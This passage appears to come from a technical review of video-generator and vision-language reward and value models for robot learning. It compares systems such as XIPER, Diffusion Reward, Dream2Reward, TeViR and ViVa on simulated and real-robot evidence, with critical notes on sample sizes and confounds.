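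Real scenes also contain more that a video model can't predict. In *Diffusion Reward*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained video models on real and simulated robot footage and measured how closely the predicted frames matched the true ones. Their diffusion model reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 33.6 decibels on simulated video and 27.5 on real video, which means the squared error was about four times as large on real video. The tasks also differed, so the camera may not account for the whole difference.

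Some of this variation comes from the camera and surroundings, as when daylight changes, the camera adjusts its exposure, or people walk past. It can change TADPoLe's score even if the robot repeats exactly the same motion.

### No direct test found

Limited searches of preprints up to early December 2026 found no test of a frozen, text-prompted image or video generator as a reward on real-robot images, though one may exist. Luo and colleagues also evaluated their adapted video models only in simulation.

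As a first test, researchers could use TADPoLe to score existing recordings of successful, failed and idle attempts from the same camera, under the right prompt and a wrong one. This would need no robot time. The idle recordings matter because a frozen generator's scores may depend more on the objects in the picture than on what the robot does with them.

In a later comparison in simulation, Wang and colleagues used TADPoLe as a baseline for GenReward on five of the harder Meta-World tasks, where it did worse than the other reward models. In the bin-picking example they show, the arm never touched the object. Their agents learned from camera images with a different algorithm, and episodes lasted only 256 steps, so the result doesn't contradict TADPoLe's earlier successes. But it shows that the reward can fail even without the added difficulty of real cameras.

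Frozen generators can also help plan robot motion from real images. In *EmboAlign* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a pretrained video generator took an image of a real scene and an instruction, and generated many possible videos of the task. Other models then rejected implausible videos and corrected the motion before the robot carried it out. Across six tasks, the overall success rate was 43.3 percentage points higher than the strongest baseline's. The generator produced usable motion from real images without task-specific training, but some of its videos showed objects passing through one another or drifted from the instruction. It was not used to score the robot's own behaviour.

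The closest comparison among frozen rewards that take a prompt is a vision-language model. *TOPReward* (2026) gives such a model a robot video and a statement that the video completes the instruction, then uses the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True" as the reward. The paper finds that this score tends to rise during successful demonstrations.

*ViVa* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported less favourable results on recordings of real two-armed robots folding a shirt, packing a box and tidying a paper roll. TOPReward's correlations with task progress were 0.12, 0.50 and 0.32, in that order. GVL, which asks a vision-language model to judge progress in shuffled frames, scored 0.28, −0.08 and −0.10. Both methods were baselines in a paper proposing a competing method, and both judged only a sparse sample of frames. Still, the low correlations show that photographic input doesn't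 by itself make a frozen model a reliable judge of long robot tasks.

The rest of the evidence comes from models that learned from robot or simulator footage. These include Diffusion Reward, TeViR, ViVa, XIPER, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026), and the reward model in *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

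| System | Data for the reward or value model | Text sets the task? | Test on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIPER | Simulated expert videos, random footage from simulator and robot | No | Scored recordings only |
| Diffusion Reward | Expert videos of the robot | No | Scored recordings, trained a policy on recorded data |
| Dream2Reward | Successful robot demonstrations | Yes | Trained policies on recorded data |
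| TeViR | 30 expert videos per task and camera view | Yes | Trained policies on the robot, with human help |
| ViVa | About 20 hours of demonstrations, plus attempts labelled as success or failure | No | Trained policies over two rounds of attempts |

### Making real frames look simulated

XIPER translates real images into simulator images before scoring them, which is the opposite direction from RoboRender. It builds on VIPER, an earlier method that trains a video model on expert videos and rewards an agent when the model assigns a high probability to the agent's next frame. VIPER assumes that the expert and the agent look alike.

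Yang and colleagues add a translation network $T$ that converts a frame of the agent into the style of the expert videos. The reward is

$$r_t = \ln p\big(T(o_t) \mid T(o_{t-16}),\ldots,T(o_{t-1})\big)$$

where $p$ is the video model's probability for the translated frame, given the 16 translated frames before it. The translation network learns from unpaired footage of random movement in both settings, so nobody has to match frames by hand. In the simulated experiments, the researchers collected 50 episodes of each kind of footage for every task. The full reward also includes a bonus for exploration.

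The paper tested XIPER on standard simulated bodies, with two kinds of difference between the expert and the learning agent. In eight tasks the expert was orange and the agent grey, and in three others the agent had a thicker body. Agents trained on camera images for 10 million steps, with three runs per task. XIPER beat all the baselines on most tasks. The paper reports nine wins out of 12, although it lists only 11 tasks.

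VIPER's results in these tests are more informative about the rendering gap. Without translation, it did reasonably well when only the colour changed, but its performance collapsed on the thicker bodies. The thicker bodies also moved differently, but XIPER's agents had the same bodies and learned the tasks, so the physics alone can't explain the collapse. For this kind of model, shape mattered more than colour. That need not conflict with the large effect of recolouring on the CLIP reward, since the orange and grey used here are both plain simulator colours and neither makes the frame look more like a photograph.

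Translation can fail on tasks that depend on small visual details. With a somewhat worse translation network, agents could do as well as before on movement tasks that tolerate small errors, but they failed completely at balancing a pole. An error of a few pixels may not matter for a running agent, but it can hide the small tilt that a balancing agent has to correct. Grasping with a real arm may be similarly sensitive.

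Yang and colleagues tested the method on recordings of a real Lynx arm reaching for a target. The video model had learned only from simulated expert videos, while the translation network had learned from random footage of the simulated and real arms. Translation removed the cables and other hardware that the simulator doesn't draw. The scores for the real episodes closely followed the true task reward, but the researchers showed this only in plots of episodes and did not train a policy on the real arm.

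This is the best evidence that a reward without any real expert videos can work on real images, but it falls short of supporting the claim about frozen generators. The video model never processes a real image, so it does not have to model how real scenes look. It also needs expert videos from simulation for every task, which a text description cannot replace. Reaching is also a simple test because the arm's position almost determines the reward. In a task with a soft or unusual object, the translation network might remove something the reward depends on, just as it removed the cables.

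### Learning from a robot's successful videos

Diffusion Reward avoids translation by training on expert videos from the same setting. The video model receives two past frames and generates the next one from random noise. If the past frames come from expert behaviour, the model has learned what follows, and its generated frames resemble one another. After unfamiliar behaviour they vary more. The reward is the negative of this variation, measured as conditional entropy:

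$$r = -H\big(p(z_k \mid z_{k-2}, z_{k-1})\big)$$

where $z_k$ is the encoding of frame $k$. In simulation, the similarity between generated frames (1 means identical) was 0.941 after expert frames and 0.829 after random ones.

For the real-robot ranking, Huang and colleagues filmed a robot hand on a Franka arm picking up a bowl. People operated the robot for ten expert and ten random videos, and the reward was generally higher for the expert ones. If all ten expert videos scored above all ten random ones, random scores would produce that order only once in 184,756 tries. But the model trained on expert demonstrations of this one task, and the description of the test doesn't mention setting any of the ten expert videos aside. High scores could partly reflect footage the model had already seen. Expert videos are also easy to tell apart from random movement, so near misses, such as a hand that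 closes just beside the bowl, would be a better test.

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy to press a real button. They trained the reward model on 50 expert videos, used it to label recorded data, and trained the policy on that data alone, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The policy pressed the button at a position it hadn't encountered and did considerably better than one trained with VIPER's reward.

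The result shows that a diffusion-based reward can help train a real robot, but not how much of the policy's ability came from the reward. The learning algorithm, DrQ+BC, also trains the policy to copy recorded actions, so a robot could learn to press a button from expert recordings even if the reward were uninformative. The comparison with VIPER suggests that the reward matters, since both policies had the same opportunity to copy. No online trial tested whether a policy could exploit the reward's errors on the real robot.

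Dream2Reward replaces predictability with a direct comparison of movements. A generator receives the instruction and recent frames, then predicts how the image encoding would change if the attempt were going well. The reward compares the predicted change with the actual one. Let $a$ be the cosine of the angle between the two changes, and let $m$ be the length of the shorter one divided by the length of the longer. With the published settings, the reward is essentially

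$$r = a\,m - 0.3\,(1-m)$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. A robot that changes the scene as predicted earns 1. One that moves it in the right direction but twice as far has $m = 0.5$ and earns 0.35. Standing still makes $m$ nearly 0 and costs about 0.3, while moving the scene the opposite way by the right amount costs 1.

This design addresses two problems with frozen generators. An idle robot receives a penalty, so it can't earn a high reward just by looking like the right object. And because the reward scores changes, much of what stays constant in the picture cancels out. Zhang and colleagues report that this reward produced stronger policies than rewards based on estimated progress, including in offline training on four real tabletop tasks. The text prompt helps set the task, but the generator learned the link between text and movement from successful robot demonstrations, so a new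 prompt may not be enough for a new skill.

### TeViR on a real arm

TeViR comes closest to the original idea of a reward from a prompted generator. In the real-robot experiments, a Franka arm learned two tasks, whose prompts were "Put the carrot into the plate" and "Pull open the sliding compartment". Chen and colleagues added ten paraphrases of each prompt to vary the training text.

As a first check, the researchers scored three attempts at the drawer task. In one the arm hardly moved, in another it failed to grasp the handle, and in the last it succeeded. The scores ranked the attempts correctly, including the failed grasp, which is a useful near miss. However, random scores would produce the right order one time in six.

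Policies trained with TeViR succeeded in 100% of episodes on both tasks. Policies trained with only a success signal reached 65% on one task and 90% on the other after the same number of training steps. These figures are running averages over 20 episodes, so the gap is seven episodes on the first task and only two on the second. A gap of seven is hard to attribute to chance within those episodes, but repeated training runs could still differ, especially since HIL-SERL, the learning method, lets a person intervene during training. Chen and colleagues say they kept the amount of intervention consistent between the methods.

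The reward for the real-robot policies included both the video reward and the output of a separate image classifier that detected whether the task was complete. The paper's introduction lists a 29.0% improvement on real tasks among results obtained without environmental rewards. That number matches the rise from an average of 77.5% to 100% in these experiments, so it appears to come from runs that used the classifier. The experiments therefore show that goal videos can speed up learning when a success signal already exists, but not that they could replace that signal.

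As in simulation, TeViR's generator first had to learn from expert videos. For the real robot, people recorded these by operating the arm remotely. A sentence can select a task from the training data, but the real-robot experiments didn't test whether it could specify a new one.

### A value model from a pretrained generator

ViVa is the only one of these systems that starts from a large generator trained on internet video. Lv and colleagues adapted Wan2.2 to estimate value, the expected future outcome from the current situation. Unlike a reward, which scores what has just happened, a value estimate can show whether an action has improved the robot's prospects.

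The adapted network receives images from three cameras and the robot's joint readings. It predicts the joint readings 50 steps later and a single number for the value. No text prompt appears among its inputs. For step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps, the training target is

$$G_t = \frac{T-t}{T} + \begin{cases}0 & \text{if the episode succeeds}\\ 1 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

On the scale as printed, a lower number is better because it means less of the task remains. The evaluation counts a rise in value as progress, so the researchers must reverse the scale at some point.

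They used the value model in RECAP, a method that improves a robot policy by estimating which of its actions led to better outcomes. The policy went through two rounds of attempts and retraining. The comparison method used the same procedure with a value model built on a vision-language model.

| Policy | Shirt folding | Box packing | Paper roll | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, imitation only | 50% | 50% | 20% | 40.0% |
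| RECAP with vision-language value model | 70% | 60% | 60% | 63.3% |
| RECAP with ViVa | 90% | 70% | 80% | 80.0% |

All the rates are multiples of ten, which suggests ten trials per task. If so, ViVa doubled the starting policy's successes from 12 to 24 out of 30, but it beat the other value model by only five successes, a difference that could be due to chance.

Whether learning from internet video helped at all is more relevant to the rendering gap. Lv and colleagues trained the same network without Wan2.2's pretrained weights and measured how each version responded to important moments in 50 recordings per task. A good value model's output should rise when the robot completes a stage and fall when it makes an error. A model whose output always rises would detect every completed stage but no errors, so both rates matter. The table gives the share of completed stages detected, followed by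 the share of errors detected.

| Value model | Shirt folding | Box packing | Paper roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViVa | 99% / 100% | 73% / 61% | 76% / 78% |
| ViVa without pretrained weights | 77% / 50% | 52% / 52% | 49% / 67% |
| Vision-language value model | 41% / 50% | 77% / 51% | 70% / 67% |

Pretraining improved the detection of completed stages by 21 to 27 points on every task, which is consistent enough to indicate that the network learned something useful about real-robot images from internet video. The error rates for shirt folding are less reliable. They are always 0%, 50% or 100% across the paper's variants, which suggests that very few errors entered the calculation.

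That knowledge became useful only after training on hours of robot footage with success labels. The network also outputs a learned number, whereas TADPoLe computes its score by comparing noise predictions. The result is therefore encouraging for adapted generators but doesn't show that TADPoLe's score would work on the same images.

Lv and colleagues also tried ViVa on recordings of a robot folding trousers, which the training data did not include. Its correlation with progress was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the vision-language value model, and it detected 64% of completed stages, compared with 40%. They did not test error detection on trousers because they consider it still too difficult on new objects without larger-scale pretraining. Trousers are also similar to shirts, and they did not train a policy to fold trousers.
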